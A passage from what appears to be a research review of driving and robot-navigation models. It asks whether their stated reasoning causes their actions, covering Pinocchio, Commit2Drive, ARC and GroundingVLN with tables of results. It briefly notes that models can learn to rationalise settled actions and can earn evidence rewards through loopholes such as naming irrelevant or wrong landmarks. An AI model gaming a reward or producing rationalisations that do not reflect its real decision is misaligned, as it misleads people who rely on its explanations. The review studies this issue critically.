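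The scores are harder to interpret because Gemini wrote the reference explanations, labelled Pinocchio's training data, and judged the results in the table. A driving model trained with a critic that imitates Gemini could learn Gemini's mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them. The comparison with human labels doesn't rule this out, because it used examples from the critic's dataset rather than the finished driving model's answers.

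Another reward the researchers tried came closer to training the model's paths to depend on its reasoning text. The reward was higher when the model assigned its path a higher probability after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. This version passed all five checks 43.9% of the time, barely more often than the version trained on path error alone. Its paths might still have come to depend more on the text without the text becoming more accurate. Consistency scores don't measure that dependence, but rewriting the reasoning of both versions would show which version's paths depend on it more.

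### New hazards in 66 scenes

Foutter and colleagues did edit the images, using Gemini to add a single hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared the models' answers before and after the edit. To succeed overall, a model had to notice the hazard, adapt its path to it, and connect the two.

| | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, and connected |
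|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the general judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on path error only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5 comes from the last column, where 7.6% of 66 scenes is five successes and 4.6% is three. A difference of two scenes is far too small to show that training for consistency helps with rare hazards. In the path column, the consistency-trained model has 21 successes and Alpamayo-1.5 has 10, but the two models differ in much more than their reward. The version trained only on path error, which started from the same model as the consistency-trained one, has 16.

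In the same column, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded properly in 21 scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, a visible hazard evidently affected the path even though the reasoning didn't clearly identify it.

### Making the path depend on the stated decision

Other researchers directly train a model's actions to depend on its decisions, by showing it what to do under several of them. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) had a driving model state one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target value such as the speed to reach. For each scene, they kept the recorded path and added a re-timed version for every other decision that was safe and legal. Because the image is the same each time, the model can produce the right path only by using the decision.

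Zhang, Shum and Breckon then forced the decision to a different value, and the planned path followed it on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive, an earlier model with a similar design. When they trained on the recorded decision alone, without the extra paths, the share of frames on which the planned path contradicted the stated decision rose from 2.0% to 25.0%.

The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames in the simulator, because the car replans constantly and rarely completes a plan. Like most tests that rewrite a stated reason, this one changed the decision, so it doesn't show whether "the light is red" contributed to the choice to stop.

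Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, trained two robot-arm models on fuller reasoning that includes the relevant facts, why they matter and what effect the action should have. With ordinary training, one of the models, π0.5, made nearly the same movements even when given reasoning that contradicted the demonstration. So they replaced about 5% of the reasoning texts with contradictory ones and penalised the model when it still stayed close to the demonstrated movement. The penalty should stop the model from ignoring the text, but a model could avoid the penalty by attending only to the line that names the action. The other model, which has a larger language component, already responded to contradictory text, and adding the penalty brought no measurable gain.

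Tying reasoning to action may also do harm if the actions come from a narrow range of situations. Chembu and colleagues asked driving models, and the general VLMs they were built from, which things in a scene affect the car. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below its base model, and two models built on the same Qwen VLM lost 2.3 and 11.2 points. The researchers attribute the losses to the rewards. They found the largest losses where a reward linked reasoning to familiar paths and the smallest where it graded answers independently of the action. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and nobody retrained one of them with only the reward changed.

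### Tying reasoning to points in the image

GroundingVLN attaches its evidence to coordinates, which makes the evidence easier to check. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding VLN*, trained the model to follow written directions through simulated buildings. As it reasons, it marks each landmark it mentions with a point in the current view and uses a separate tag for landmarks it has seen before. It then chooses to move, turn or stop. If it moves, it marks a spot on the floor, and ordinary route-planning software takes it there. On a route from a kitchen to a bedroom, for instance, it recalled the sink and the oven, worked out that it hadn't yet passed them, and picked a spot further along the aisle.

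The training set has 188,000 examples from 21,000 recorded routes. Software derived the correct action and target from each route, and a large VLM then wrote out the reasoning. NoRA's annotators worked in the opposite order, giving the facts and reasons before any action. Gemini also saw the recorded path when it wrote the explanations for Foutter and colleagues. Examples like these teach a model to rationalise, that is, to produce good reasons for an action that is already settled.

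After this stage came reinforcement learning on 16,000 of the examples. When the right action is to move, the main reward is

reward = 0.30 × action + 0.20 × current subtask + 0.50 × target

and the model can earn a bonus of 0.10 for its evidence. To get the bonus it has to mention all the landmarks in the reference answer and place its points on them, but only if its navigation decision is also correct. Li, Han and colleagues added this condition because the reference landmarks contain some errors.

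The bonus depends on whether the right kinds of object appear in the reasoning, but not on whether they support the move. Mentioning irrelevant landmarks is not penalized when the decision is right. A point also counts if it lands on any object with the right name, so a model that should have cited the door on the left can get credit for marking the door on the right.

GroundingVLN navigated more successfully than the earlier models in the comparison. It stopped within three metres of the goal on 69.9% of routes in R2R-CE and 75.1% in RxR-CE, two standard tests. The best earlier results in the comparison were 66.4% and 69.3%. A version trained only on R2R-CE routes reached 59.9% on RxR-CE, about 20 points ahead of the next best model. The researchers also measured success on R2R-CE with parts of the method removed.

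| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.9% |
| No landmark tags | 66.1% |
| Landmark tags not kept consistent between views | 62.2% |
| No reinforcement learning | 57.2% |

Removing reinforcement learning caused the largest drop, 12.7 points, but reinforcement learning mostly rewards the action and the target, so we can learn little about evidence from that drop. The tags added 3.8 points. Inconsistent tags lowered performance more than having no tags, which suggests that the model uses them. However, these versions were trained differently, and bad labels can harm a model's general ability to recognise and locate things even if it never uses its own tags when choosing where to go.

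In 100 episodes the researchers annotated by hand, the model chose the right action nearly twice as often when its landmarks were correct. A clear view of a well-lit kitchen makes both easier to get right, so this doesn't show that correct landmarks led to correct actions.

All these results measure task success or how often good evidence and good actions occur together. None comes from an experiment that changes the evidence to see whether the action follows. The coordinates would make such a test unusually easy. Researchers could leave the image unchanged, move the point for "sink" in the model's reasoning to the other end of the kitchen, and see whether the spot the model chooses on the floor moves too.
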